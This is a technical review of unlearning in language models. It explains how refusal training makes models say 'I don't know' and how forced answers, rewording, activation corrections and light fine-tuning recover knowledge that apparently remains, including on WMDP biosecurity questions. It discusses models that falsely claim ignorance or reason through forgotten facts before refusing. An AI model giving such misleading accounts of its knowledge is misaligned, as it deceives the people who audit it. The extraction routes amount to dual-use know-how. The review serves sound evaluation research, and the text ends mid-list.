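# Refusals in Unlearned Language Models, and What Forced Answers Show About Remaining Knowledge

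## Unlearning and the meaning of a refusal

Unlearning means changing a trained language model so that it behaves as if it had never learned certain material. Developers want it for private details, copyrighted text and dangerous technical knowledge, and they check the result mostly by asking the changed model questions about that material. The model often replies "I don't know" or "I can't help with that". Such refusals are hard to interpret because a model that has lost a fact and a model that still holds it can produce the same words. Some evaluators therefore add an instruction such as "You must answer Yes or No" and study the responses.

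Given some text, a language model computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. Software picks one, appends it and repeats the process. After the words "Wilhelm Wattenbach was born in", a model that has learned the birthplace of this nineteenth-century German historian gives high probability to the tokens that spell Rantzau, a place in Holstein. The same process produces "I don't know", usually because the opening tokens of that reply were more probable than those of an answer. The reply alone does not show how probable Rantzau still was compared with, say, Geneva.

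Developers first train a model on a very large collection of text. They can then fine-tune it by training it further on a much smaller set of examples, adjusting its weights (numerical parameters) to make the desired text more probable. Most unlearning methods are a kind of fine-tuning with an unusual target.

People want knowledge removed from models for different reasons, which set different standards for unlearning. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) lists privacy laws that let people demand deletion of their personal data, including Article 17 of the EU's data protection regulation and California's privacy acts. *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) cites the copyright lawsuits against OpenAI and Meta. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) make a safety argument. Developers already train models to refuse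 harmful requests, they argue, but attackers can get round a refusal with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to do so. A model without the knowledge could not reveal it even if jailbroken. By this argument, unlearning should protect better than a refusal does. The standard is lower where the only worry is that users might see certain information, and Yoon and colleagues grant that reliably withholding it is often enough.

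### The retrained model as the standard

The forget set is the material that unlearning should remove, and the retain set is the material the model should still know afterwards. Let D be the whole training set, F the forget set, and R the training set without F. In the strict definition that Yoon and colleagues defend, exact unlearning turns a model trained on D into one that is indistinguishable from a model trained from scratch on R. Because training involves random choices, the definition compares distributions over models rather than individual models. Approximate unlearning allows the two distributions to differ by up to a fixed tolerance under a stated measure of distance.

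Not everyone uses that definition. Feng and colleagues also describe heuristic unlearning, which aims for a model that refuses to generate forget-set content. Refusals meet that goal, but reporting them as evidence for the stricter claim is a problem.

A retrained model would settle most disputes, but one hardly ever exists. Training a large model once can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026), and outside researchers usually lack the original training data. Even a developer with the money and the data may not know what to leave out. Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026) observe in *What to Forget in Unlearning?* that someone who wants a model to stop reproducing a song cannot say which documents, quotations and near-copies in a trillion-token collection are responsible.

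TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024), avoids this problem by using a small set of invented facts. The researchers had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write twenty questions and answers about each, such as what genre Carmen Montenegro mostly writes in (historical fiction). These people could not have appeared in any model's original training data. The researchers then fine-tuned models on the full set. In Llama-2-7B this raised ROUGE, a measure of word overlap with the correct answer that runs from 0 to 1, from 0.36 to 0.98. The forget set is 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. The reference model is another copy fine-tuned on only the remaining authors, which takes little compute.

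Maini and colleagues compare the unlearned model with this reference by computing a truth ratio for each forget-set question. The ratio is the average probability of several wrong answers divided by the probability of a reworded correct one. A statistical test checks whether the two models' ratios could plausibly come from the same distribution. A known flaw is that a model reduced to gibberish can pass, because it assigns equally low probabilities to right and wrong answers. The researchers therefore also measure how well each model performs outside the forget set.

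The other usual test set is WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, which consists of four-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. Li and colleagues describe 4,157 questions; *Exploration Hacking* (2026) gives 3,668 for the public release. The questions cover precursors, neighbours and components of dangerous knowledge, since publishing the knowledge itself would help attackers. The forget set is separate from the test questions. For example, *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) uses research papers and documents from the hazardous fields as the forget set and general text from Wikitext as the retain set, then tests the model on the multiple-choice questions. WMDP comes with no retrained model for comparison, so evaluators compare scores with the 25% expected from guessing.

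Researchers disagree about whether a model retrained without a fact would say "I don't know" when asked about it. Sun, Manakul and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation*, expect that it would. They define unlearning as restoring the uncertainty of a model trained without the fact, and they treat refusal as its sign because a well-behaved chat model declines when it has no answer. Yoon and colleagues argue that a retrained model may instead make up something plausible, or may answer correctly because the same fact survives elsewhere in its data. *Confess What You Know* (2026) contains a small example that supports them. Asked about one of TOFU's invented authors, the reference model that had never seen the fact produced broken, repetitive text, while a model unlearned by the paper's own method politely professed uncertainty. This is one question put to one model, and the result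 may also reflect how TOFU works, since its reference model has just been fine-tuned on nothing but answered questions about authors. Still, it shows that an unlearned model that says "I don't know" can differ from a model that never saw the fact, which is the standard for unlearning.

### One question in three formats

Sun and colleagues use Wattenbach's birthplace to illustrate the formats in which evaluators ask about a forgotten fact.

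An open-ended question, such as "Where was Wilhelm Wattenbach born?", lets the model word its own answer. Evaluators commonly score the reply by its overlap with the correct answer. A refusal and a wrong answer such as "Berlin" both score low, so evaluators cannot tell from a low score whether the model declined to answer or has learned a wrong answer.

A model that says yes to every yes-or-no question will correctly answer "Was Wilhelm Wattenbach born in Rantzau?" Each question like this therefore needs to be paired with one that suggests a false answer, such as "Was Wilhelm Wattenbach born in Geneva?" When half the questions suggest the true answer and half suggest a false one, guessing scores 50% on average.

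A multiple-choice question lists the candidates: Vienna, Rantzau or Berlin. The chance level is one in three here, and one in four on WMDP.

The last two formats permit so few answers that an evaluator can read off the probability of each one, regardless of what the model would have written by itself. But a model can still refuse in any format. It could reply "I don't know" to the Rantzau question, for example, so evaluators add an instruction that rules out that reply. An answer given under this instruction is a forced answer.

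### Three states behind "I don't know"

Suppose an unlearned model replies "I don't know" to the open-ended question. At least three different conditions of the model could lie behind this.

The fact may be gone. If so, the weights no longer make Rantzau a likelier answer than general knowledge alone would, and the reply is accurate.

The model may instead have learned to refuse questions about Wattenbach while the link to Rantzau remains intact. *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* (2026), which deals with models that handle images as well as text, warns that judging only by whether the answer disappears can conceal intact knowledge in this way. Gu, Du and colleagues (2026) call this masked knowledge in *Unlearners Can Lie*.

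The model may instead avoid any question that contains the name "Wilhelm Wattenbach", almost regardless of what the question asks. Gu and colleagues saw something close to this in preliminary experiments. Fine-tuning on "I don't know" replies tended to tie the phrase to particular patterns of wording, and it often failed when they reworded the question. A refusal of this kind doesn't show whether the birthplace is still in the weights.

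These conditions predict different things once the model has to answer:

| Condition | Rantzau and Geneva, yes or no | Vienna, Rantzau or Berlin | Birthplace question without the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact gone | About as likely to say yes to one as to the other | Close to one third each | A guess or a refusal |
| Fact withheld | Yes to Rantzau, no to Geneva | Rantzau | Probably Rantzau, if the description identifies him |
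| Name avoided | The same reply to both, or a malformed one | A choice unrelated to the places, or a malformed reply | Rantzau, if the fact is still there |

For the last column, an evaluator might ask for the birthplace of the historian who became archivist at Breslau in 1855 and was later a professor at Heidelberg and Berlin.

Real results are less clear-cut than the table, because general knowledge biases the guesses even when the fact is gone. Wattenbach and Rantzau both sound like German names, so a model that was never trained on information about Wattenbach might well prefer Rantzau to Geneva. Sun and colleagues note that names may suggest nationalities. The unlearned model should therefore be compared with the retrained model, which would have the same bias; the chance level only approximates that comparison. Residual knowledge is whatever information about the forget set the unlearned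 model has beyond what the retrained model has.

Forced answers are also better at exposing a withheld fact than at telling the other two conditions apart. A model that says yes to both Rantzau and Geneva may be reacting to Wattenbach's name, or it may have lost the fact and tend to say yes when unsure. Asking the same two questions about another obscure historian would help, because a general tendency to say yes should appear there too, but a reaction to Wattenbach's name should not. Harmless questions that mention Wattenbach serve a similar purpose. An instruction to answer might also stop the avoidance altogether, so that a surviving fact comes through and the model looks just like one that was withholding it.

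How much the forgetting depends on the person's name varies with the method. *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures* (2026) compares unlearning methods on Llama-3.1-8B using probes that leave the name out. Several methods then stayed close to the original model on measures of how much information came back, so much of their forgetting was apparently tied to the name. Avoidance can also spread to neighbouring subjects, though not always by much. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) tests a method that trains a model towards the reply "No idea". The test used 400 questions close to the forgotten topics, each in ten wordings, and 4.2% of the 4,000 replies were refusals or garbled repetitions of refusal words. The rate was 0.5% for questions about space missions and 9.0% for those close to the Cod Wars, the fishing disputes between Britain and Iceland. Avoidance is better thought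 of as a matter of degree, and one model may show it on some subjects and not on others.

### Claiming ignorance and declining to help

The reply "I don't know" makes a claim about what the model has learned, and that claim is false if the weights still favour Rantzau as the birthplace. "I can't help with that" makes no such claim, so it is compatible with full knowledge of the birthplace or none.

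*Cannot or Should Not?* (2024), a general classification of refusals, draws its main line in nearly the same place, between what a model cannot do and what it should not do. But a refusal's wording is not a reliable guide to its cause. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), another such classification, notes that what models claim to be doing in a reply often differs from what they do. In unlearning, the wording is also unreliable because the developer often chose it. Maini and colleagues trained one of their models on a hundred variants of "I do not know the answer". Nearly all express ignorance ("I haven't learned about that topic"), and a few could be read either way ("I'm not sure I can help with that"). In *Learning to Refuse* (2024), Liu, Zhu and colleagues preferred replies that name the person and express unwillingness, such as "Sorry, I'm unable to discuss Darrell Hammond". They wanted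 to teach the model whose information to protect, and they found that plain "I don't know" training made it refuse too many questions about other people.

Consistently correct forced answers show that a model's earlier output was wrong if it stated that the model did not know the answer. If the model had only declined to answer, they don't contradict its output, but they do show that a simple change of prompt defeats the protection. The damage to a person who asked for deletion may be the same in both cases.

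Published refusal rates do not always separate explicit refusals from statements of uncertainty. Gu and colleagues' rejection rate counts both, whereas Sun and colleagues count replies stating that the model has no information. Their figures are not directly comparable because they measure different behaviours.

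## How unlearned models come to refuse

The most direct way to get "I don't know" from a model is to train the model to write it. A developer replaces the correct answer to each question in the forget set with a refusal, then fine-tunes the model on the altered pairs. Maini and colleagues included this technique, called relabelling, among the baselines they published with TOFU in January 2024. None of those baselines unlearned effectively in their tests, but later kinds of refusal training build on relabelling.

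For each question x, the training software picks a refusal r and computes a loss, −log p(r | x), where p(r | x) is the model's probability of producing the whole refusal after that question. The loss is zero if the model is certain to give that refusal and grows as the refusal becomes less probable. Each training step changes the weights slightly to lower the loss. The formula doesn't include the original answer, so Rantzau becomes less probable only because all the probabilities have to add up to one.

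Liu and colleagues measured the effect on Llama-3-8B-Instruct in July 2024. They chose 466 real people about whom the model answered at least 16 of 20 questions correctly, and put a tenth of them in the forget set. They trained on half of each person's questions and tested on the other half. Relabelling lowered accuracy by 96% on the forgotten people, but also by 97% on everyone else. The training included no questions that the model should still answer, so the model learned to refuse those too.

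Developers therefore add a retain term to the loss. One version trains the model on correct answers from the retain set, and another penalises it for departing from the original model's probabilities on those questions. With the first version, relabelling removed 90% of the accuracy on forgotten people and kept 61% of the accuracy on the others. With the second, it removed 96% and kept 52%.

### Preferring the refusal to the answer

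Another kind of refusal training uses the original answer explicitly. It borrows direct preference optimization (DPO), a loss that developers normally use to train a model on pairs of replies after people have marked which reply they prefer. In unlearning, the refusal takes the place of the preferred reply and the original answer takes the place of the rejected one. For a single question, the loss is:

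L = −log σ( β × [ log( p(r | x) / p₀(r | x) ) − log( p(a | x) / p₀(a | x) ) ] )

Here x is the question, r is the refusal and a is the original answer. Probabilities under the model being trained are written p, and those under a frozen copy from before unlearning are written p₀. The first ratio measures how much likelier the refusal has become, and the second measures the same for the answer. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and the constant β controls how quickly the loss levels off. At the start both ratios are 1, so the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.693. It falls towards zero as the first ratio grows relative to the second.

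Suppose, with invented figures, that a model has only four possible replies to the question about Wattenbach's birthplace:

| Reply | Probability before | Probability after | Share after, without the refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" | 0.001 | 0.980 | – |
| Rantzau | 0.900 | 0.014 | 70% |
| Berlin | 0.060 | 0.004 | 20% |
| Geneva | 0.039 | 0.002 | 10% |

The refusal is now 980 times as probable as before and Rantzau about 1/64 as probable, which makes the expression in square brackets 11.05. With β = 1 the loss is about 0.00002, so further training would change the model very little. Yet Rantzau is still the most probable alternative to a refusal. If the refusal is ruled out and the other probabilities stay in proportion, the model picks Rantzau 70% of the time.

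Liu and colleagues set β to 0.1, which makes the loss level off more slowly. In this example the loss would be 0.286, so training would continue. But making all three places ten times less probable would lower the loss to 0.233 and leave Rantzau's share at 70%. Berlin and Geneva do not appear in the formula, so the loss does not depend on whether Rantzau is more probable than they are. Training may well push Rantzau below Berlin, since the second ratio bears directly on Rantzau, but nothing requires it to.

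The preference loss can also cause little forgetting of any kind. In Liu and colleagues' tests, it lowered accuracy on the people to be forgotten by only 22% to 32%, depending on the retain term.

Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, found signs that the original answers survive training with this loss, which they chose partly because a model that has learned to prefer "I don't know" is less likely to make something up. They translated TOFU into four more languages and unlearned 1% of its fictional authors. When they trained and unlearned Qwen2.5-7B in English, its score on the English forget questions fell from 93 to about 3. The early and middle layers hardly changed, and most of the change was in the later layers, which turn internal representations into words. Adding a single correction to the model's activations while it answered recovered about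 half of the lost knowledge in Qwen and 90% in Gemma2-9B. They computed the correction by comparing the model before and after unlearning, so someone with only the unlearned model could not repeat this step. Still, one fixed correction could hardly contain the answers to forty different questions, which suggests that the answers were still in the weights.

### The wording of the refusal

Relabelling with a single sentence may teach the model little beyond that sentence, so developers often draw refusals from a pool. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4 write 100 templates with a slot for the person's name. These include both kinds of refusal described in the previous section. In one template, the person is "outside the realm of my knowledge", while another reads "I'm not authorized to discuss" followed by the name. Because training picks templates at random, the same model can give ignorance as the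 reason in one reply and a prohibition in the next, even though its knowledge is the same.

Naming the person did help the model tell whom to protect. With the second kind of retain term, it raised the share of accuracy kept on other people from 52% to 64%. Liu and colleagues then added questions with swapped names. For example, they took a question about Robert Burns's nationality, replaced his name with that of Darrell Hammond, who was in the forget set, and paired the new question with a refusal. For retained people, they paired such questions with the original model's replies. This raised the figure to 68%. Training on swapped names also teaches the model to react to the name whatever the question asks, so good scores here are compatible with the name avoidance described earlier.

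JensUn, the method that *Unlearning That Lasts* introduces, uses one fixed refusal, "No idea". It repeats the phrase, cuts it to the length of the original answer, and trains the model towards it token by token. Its main change is to use the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a bounded measure of the distance between two probability distributions, as the loss. Ordinary relabelling pushes hardest at the start, when the refusal is least probable. The retain term is then still zero, because the model has not yet moved away from the original, so nothing opposes the push and general abilities suffer. JensUn pushes much less at that point. If q is the probability of the next refusal token, the push on the model's raw token scores has size 2(1 − q) under the ordinary loss and q(1 − q) log((1 + q)/q) under JensUn. At q = 0.001 that is about 2.0 against 0.007.

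The researchers tested both losses on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with 100 questions about minor historical facts. They asked each question in many wordings and counted it as correct if the model answered any of them correctly. The original model got 76% of the questions right, compared with 1% after unlearning with the ordinary loss and none after JensUn. Another model then compared each unlearned model's replies to everyday instructions with the original model's, where a score of 0.5 means equally good. JensUn scored 0.48 and the ordinary loss 0.36. When the researchers changed the refusal to "Don't know that", JensUn again left no correct answers and scored 0.44, so the exact phrase seems to matter little.

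Both models had learned the same refusal and gave almost no correct answers. After the researchers fine-tuned them on unrelated general-knowledge questions, the model trained with the ordinary loss answered 40% of the forget set correctly, while the JensUn model answered 3%. The ordinary loss had therefore left much of the knowledge in place. JensUn may have removed more of it, or it may have made the refusal harder to undo.

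Reasoning models complicate the choice of refusal because they write out their reasoning before they answer. *R-TOFU* (Yoon, Jeung and No, 2025) added such reasoning to the TOFU questions and compared three training targets on one model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. "Answer IDK" replaces only the final answer and leaves the reasoning out of training. "Direct IDK" replaces both with "I don't know". "Reasoned IDK" replaces the reasoning with a plausible attempt that grows hesitant and ends in uncertainty. The loss is plain relabelling with a retain term, although the paper calls it "preference optimization".

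With 1% of the data to forget, the scores were as follows (higher is better throughout):

| Target | General usefulness | Answers forgotten | Reasoning forgotten | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoned IDK | 0.6037 | 0.6750 | 0.5347 | 0.6045 |
| Answer IDK | 0.6790 | 0.9184 | 0.0816 | 0.5597 |
| Direct IDK | 0.6949 | 0.3433 | 0.4072 | 0.4818 |

Answer IDK has by far the best score for forgotten answers and the worst for forgotten reasoning. A model trained this way can work through the forgotten facts in its reasoning and then say it does not know, so anyone who reads only the final reply would judge it the most successful of the three. Yoon and colleagues argue that Reasoned IDK does better overall because the hesitant reasoning blocks ways the model could reconstruct the answer. Reasoned IDK's lead is not very stable. At 5% of the data it scored 0.4758, almost level with Answer IDK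 at 0.4737, and at 10% it scored 0.4002, with Direct IDK second at 0.3860.

### Methods that leave the reply open

Other methods aim to damage the knowledge without specifying what the model should write instead. The oldest, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training to make the original answer less probable. Its loss has no lower limit, so training can continue until the model is useless. In the tests in *Unlearning That Lasts*, it left the model with no correct answers on either the forget set or the retain set.

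*Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) proposed a remedy known as NPO. It starts from the DPO loss and drops the preferred reply, because a forget set contains only answers to avoid. In the notation above, the loss is (2/β) × log(1 + (p(a | x)/p₀(a | x))^β). It approaches zero as the answer becomes much less probable than it was before unlearning, so the updates shrink and the model is more likely to remain usable.

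NPO and DPO share a weakness because both measure an answer's probability relative to a frozen model's. The loss is the same whether the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.09 or from 0.09 to 0.009, although in the first case the answer may still be the model's most likely one. Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) make a related objection in *CALIBURN*, that the fixed reference gives weak penalties for answers the original model was sure of, which need the most unlearning.

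Li and colleagues introduced representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) together with the WMDP benchmark. RMU trains the model so that text from the forget set pushes a middle layer's activations towards a random direction, while ordinary text leaves them close to their original values. Later layers then receive scrambled activations whenever the forgotten subject comes up.

Neither method determines where the lost probability goes. It can go to a false birthplace, so that the model invents an answer, or to tokens that make no sense together. *Unlearning That Lasts* rejects such methods partly because they risk replacing information with hallucinations. In *Distinguishable Deletion*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) had an AI judge rate replies to TOFU forget questions for fluency, relevance, correctness and freedom from invention. With Llama-3.1-8B, the original model scored 6.1, RMU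 0.3 and NPO 1.0, while DPO, which specifies a reply, scored 7.3. NPO's score varied widely between models and was 4.5 on Llama-3.2-1B. A score near zero suggests broken text more than fluent invention, so RMU's failures here were probably worse than wrong answers.

Sun and colleagues found with their method, DF-MCQ, that models can also refuse when the training data contains no refusals. A refusal alone therefore doesn't show what training produced it.

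### Erasing and refusing as separate tasks

Some methods from 2026 try to combine the advantages of both approaches. *Distinguishable Deletion* explains that lowering the probability of chosen answers produces gibberish or fabrications, while adding a refusal to an otherwise unchanged model leaves knowledge that an attacker can extract. Its method first trains the model to react differently to forgotten and retained material, then uses that difference to trigger a refusal.

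The difference is in a quantity called energy. Before a model computes probabilities, it gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, or logit. The energy is −T log Σ exp(z/T), where the sum runs over every logit z and T is a constant. High logits mean low energy, which Yang and colleagues interpret as a sign that the model has an answer ready. Training penalises the model when forget-set examples have energy below one limit or retained examples have energy above another. Both limits come from the original model's logits, with the upper half setting the limit for retained examples and the lower half setting the limit for forget-set examples.

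When the finished model answers a question, software averages the highest token energies in the reply. If the average exceeds a threshold midway between the two limits, the software discards the reply and returns a refusal from a pool of templates. Because the refusal comes from outside the model, an evaluator has to examine the discarded reply to find out what knowledge the model retains.

On a TOFU split that removes 10% of the authors, the method detected every forget-set question with Llama-3.1-8B, even under jailbreak prompts. The judge rated its replies at 8.7, and accuracy on retained material hardly changed. But energy is a doubtful measure of knowledge. Adding the same number to every logit changes the energy without changing any probability, so a model could in principle move from "known" to "unknown" without forgetting anything. The results on WMDP are better evidence because they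 do not depend on energy. Accuracy on the biosecurity questions fell from 65% to 26%, about what guessing would give, though RMU did equally well there. Accuracy on a broad general-knowledge test of school and university subjects also fell, from 59% to 53%.

*Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* puts the refusal into the model's own training. Its method has three parts, which run at the same time:

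- **Suppression.** An NPO-style loss lowers the probability of the answer itself. In "The person's name is Jasper Norwood", it acts only on the last two words, so the model doesn't lose the ability to form the sentence.
- **Refusal.** A frozen copy of the original model receives an instruction to acknowledge that the information is unavailable. The model in training writes its own replies and learns to match the copy's probabilities at each token. The software removes the forgotten answer from those probabilities first, because the copy would otherwise tend to complete a name that the reply had already begun.
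- **Retention.** On questions from the retain set, the frozen copy receives the correct answer, and the model learns to match it.

The researchers tested this on invented people with photographs and biographies. They then removed one part at a time and asked four-option multiple-choice questions with refusal ruled out. The results for Qwen3-VL-8B were:

| Training | Correct forced answers | Quality of refusals, out of 5 | Refusals on retained questions |
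|---|---|---|---|
| All three parts | 15.83% | 4.42 | 1.16% |
| No suppression | 50.00% | 4.10 | 0.53% |
| No refusal training | 58.33% | 1.09 | 0.00% |
| No retention | 8.33% | 5.00 | 100.00% |

The second row is the clearest evidence here that good refusals can coexist with knowledge. That model declined open questions almost as well as the full version, yet still picked the right answer half the time when forced to choose. The third row fits the paper's account less well. If suppression removed the knowledge and refusal training only changed the manner of replying, suppression alone should have lowered the multiple-choice score. The score was still 58%, close to the 62% before unlearning. The two parts evidently work only in combination, and it's unclear why. Removing the answer from the copy's probabilities explains little of the effect, since the score was still only 22% without that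 step.

A score of 15.83% is below the 25% chance level, so someone might improve their odds of finding the right answer by ruling out the model's first choice. The researchers checked this by ranking the four options by probability and looking for a rule, such as always taking the second, that would recover the answers. The best rule reached 30%, too close to 25% to count as a real advantage. Forgetting carried over less well to the benchmark's separate test questions, which the researchers had not used in training. Accuracy on those fell only from 61% to 40%.

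### Refusals on questions the model should answer

Refusal spreads easily to retained questions. The model in the last row of the table, trained without examples of questions to answer, refused all of them. The number of these examples also matters. Liu and colleagues used as many retained examples as forgotten ones in each round of training, so a smaller forget set also meant fewer retained examples. When they used relabelling to make the model forget 20% of the people, it kept 75% of its accuracy on the rest. When they made it forget 1%, or about five people, it kept 23%. This is a problem for privacy requests, which may well concern only a few people at a time, though a developer could use more retained examples.

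JensUn's overall spill-over rate of 4.2% consists of 3.4% refusals and 0.8% garbled text. The trained phrase, "No idea", never appeared in exactly that form, so searching for it would have missed every case. The rate was 0.9% for questions about eruptions and earthquakes, 2.8% for those close to the Salem witch trials, and 9.0% for those close to the Cod Wars. For 88% of the questions, none of the ten wordings produced a refusal.

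These figures probably understate the problem, because the 400 questions came from the retain set, which JensUn had trained the model to answer, though not in all the same wordings. On 100 retained questions not used in training, average accuracy fell from 60.1% to 56.0%, but accuracy does not separate refusals from wrong answers.

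## Why a refusal does not show that knowledge is gone

Anyone who takes a refusal as a sign of forgetting relies on an argument like this:

1. A well-behaved model refuses exactly when it lacks the answer.
2. This model refuses.
3. So this model lacks the answer.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true, but the premise that a model refuses "exactly when" it doesn't know the answer is weak. It combines two claims, that a model refuses whenever it doesn't know the answer and that it refuses only then. The argument depends on the second claim. The usual reasons for accepting the premise explain why a model that doesn't know the answer should refuse, but they don't rule out refusals from a model that knows it.

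There are good, though limited, reasons to take a refusal as a sign that knowledge is gone. A truthful person who doesn't know where Wattenbach was born says so instead of inventing a town. Gu and colleagues want the same from models, and define honesty as recognising the limits of one's knowledge and expressing them consistently. *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* makes "honest ignorance" the goal of unlearning, meaning that the model has lost the fact and acknowledges this in its replies. If developers trained a model to refuse whenever no answer stood out among its predictions, and to answer otherwise, its refusals would depend on what it knew, and each one would be evidence that a fact was missing.

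Bayes' rule gives the strength of that evidence. A refusal multiplies the odds that the fact is gone by this ratio:

P(refusal | fact gone) / P(refusal | fact kept)

If the honest model refuses 80% of the questions it can't answer and 5% of those it can, it is 16 times as likely to refuse when it lacks the answer. A refusal then turns even odds that the knowledge is missing into odds of 16 to 1. Refusal training lowers this ratio by making the model refuse more of the questions it can answer. In the invented example in the previous section, the model gave its refusal a probability of 0.98, while Rantzau was still the most probable of the other replies. For a model like that, the ratio can't exceed 1/0.98, or about 1.02, so a refusal barely changes the odds.

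Refusal training targets questions whose answers the developer wants the model to forget. The model can often answer these questions well, as in Liu and colleagues' tests, so the training teaches it to refuse questions it can answer, contrary to the first premise.

A developer can produce refusals without changing the model's weights. *REDaCT* (Maccoby and Wang, 2026) describes software that checks a reasoning model's written reasoning one sentence at a time. When a small classifier detects a fact the model is supposed to forget, the software cuts the reasoning off, inserts a vector trained to cause a refusal, and has the model continue. In tests on R-TOFU's questions about invented authors, the model refused every forget-set question and revealed no answers. It got perfect scores for refusal and forgetting, although its weights were those of the original model. On the largest forget set,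 the classifier detected material to be forgotten in the reasoning for all 400 questions, so the model was still producing the facts and the software was removing them. Maccoby and Wang acknowledge that their method mitigates leaks and deletes nothing from the weights.

A refusal also covers only the question asked. Yoon and colleagues imagine a developer who trained a model on another company's mathematical reasoning without permission and must now make the model unlearn it. The model might refuse every problem in that dataset and still be better at mathematics than it would have been without the data. Under the retraining standard, unlearning should remove that extra skill too.

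### Nine methods tested on biology questions

Gu and colleagues tested how well refusals reflect a model's knowledge by comparing nine unlearning methods on the biology part of WMDP, mainly using Zephyr-7B-beta. One method, IDK+AP, is a form of refusal training. Three (RMU, BLUR and ME+GD) scramble the model's internal representations or make its predictions more uniform. The other five, including gradient ascent and NPO, lower the probability of the original answers.

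The researchers measured each model's accuracy on the four-choice questions, where guessing scores 25%. They also asked 1,200 questions from the test set in open-ended form, with and without a reminder to refuse when unsure. They recorded how often the model refused or said it was uncertain, which they call the rejection rate.

For IDK+AP, Gu and colleagues had another model write questions from biomedical texts, and paired these with ten stock refusals. The resulting model refused far more often than models from the other two families, but its multiple-choice accuracy stayed high. They conclude that the training had masked the knowledge, and call the refusals "shallow and deceptive". "Shallow" fits the evidence better than "deceptive", because neither of the two stock refusals printed in the paper claims ignorance. One is "I cannot provide information about biological weapons or bioterrorism",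 and the other is similar.

Results on a second model, Llama-3-8B, show that refusals can be a poor indicator of what a model still knows. GradDiff here combines gradient ascent with ordinary training on the retain set, and SimNPO is a simplified version of NPO.

| Model | Correct multiple-choice answers | Open questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 71.09% | 5.92% |
| IDK+AP | 70.70% | 15.01% |
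| SimNPO | 28.44% | 0.00% |
| GradDiff | 27.81% | 0.21% |
| NPO | 27.65% | 0.21% |

IDK+AP refused most often but had lost almost no knowledge, while the three models that scored close to chance hardly ever refused. Those three were damaged more broadly (on a set of general-knowledge questions, the original model got 1,720 right, NPO 519 and SimNPO 39), so their low scores aren't evidence that they forgot only the targeted knowledge. But they do show that a model can be unable to answer and still not refuse.

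The same is true of the original Zephyr model, which had not undergone unlearning. It got 64.70% of the multiple-choice questions right. If it guessed at random when it didn't know, it knew about 53% of the answers, yet it refused only 1.85% of the open questions. The first premise may therefore be false even for ordinary models.

The figures for IDK+AP on Llama-3-8B are weaker evidence of masking than they look. The model got 29% of the multiple-choice questions wrong, so the 15% of open questions it refused could all have been ones it couldn't answer. To rule this out, an evaluator would have to compare refusals and forced answers question by question. The averages do show that refusals rose by nine percentage points while accuracy fell by only 0.4, so forgetting can hardly account for the new refusals, whichever questions the model refused.

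*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) counts an ability as concealed if a prompt, password or trigger can bring it back without changing the weights, and as erased if none of these can. By this definition, IDK+AP conceals knowledge, because changing the question format was enough to bring out correct answers. The paper classifies RMU and NPO as erasing knowledge, though it accepts that light fine-tuning can restore some of what they remove. Whether RMU erases knowledge may depend on the subject. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) used RMU to unlearn 25 facts about the Challenger disaster, and the model still produced each fact under at least one wording of the question.

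### Asking whether the model really doesn't know

Gu and colleagues also tested whether models stand by their refusals. After each refusal, they asked the model in the same conversation whether it was really sure it didn't know the answer, and told it to reply only "Yes" or "No". They counted a "Yes" or another refusal as standing by the first reply. The two-round rate is the share of all questions on which the model refused and then stood by the refusal.

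| Model | Refused at first | Refusals it stood by | Two-round rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 1.36% | 14% | 0.19% |
| RMU+IDK | 63.41% | 41% | 26.17% |
| RMU+ReVa | 60.86% | 75% | 45.42% |
| BLUR+ReVa | 64.31% | 98% | 63.00% |

The RMU+IDK model received refusal training after RMU. At first it refused slightly more often than RMU+ReVa, but it stopped refusing in most of those cases when questioned.

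Gu and colleagues' method, ReVa, produces refusals without training on any refusal text. The researchers first ask the RMU model 20 questions that no model could answer, such as how many neurons are in the brain of a particular John Smith born in Springfield, Illinois, in 1990. They strictly instruct the model to admit uncertainty, and record the activations in all 32 layers at the last token before the reply. They then average each layer's activations over the questions to get a vector r, which represents the model's state when it is about to refuse.

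They then fine-tune the model so that text from the forget set puts it in that state. For a text of n tokens, the loss at the chosen layer is:

L = (1/n) × Σ ‖ M(t) − c·r ‖²

Here M(t) is the layer's activation at token t, the sum runs over all tokens, and the constant c sets the length of the target vector. RMU uses the same formula with a random vector in place of r, and both methods add a heavily weighted retain term. Layer 18 worked best. Training took about six minutes on two graphics processors, compared with three and a half hours for IDK+AP.

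ReVa's steadier refusals probably don't reflect deeper forgetting, because RMU+IDK and RMU+ReVa both start from a model that had already lost most of the biology. Gu and colleagues' comparison of layers also counts against that explanation. When they applied ReVa at four different layers, multiple-choice accuracy stayed between 28.75% and 31.11%, while the share of refusals that the model maintained varied from 58% to 75%. Steadiness evidently depends on how the training produces the refusal. The evidence that ReVa's models had forgotten the material is their near-chance accuracy, which would be equally strong evidence if they had never refused.

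ReVa alone does not remove knowledge either. Applied to the original Zephyr model, without RMU, it left accuracy at about 64%. Gu and colleagues report refusal rates of only 1.7% to 2.7%, depending on the layer, although they say that using ReVa alone leads to "superficial refusal".

The follow-up question is also an imperfect test of steadiness:

- A "yes" counts as standing by the refusal, so a model that says yes to everything would get a perfect score.
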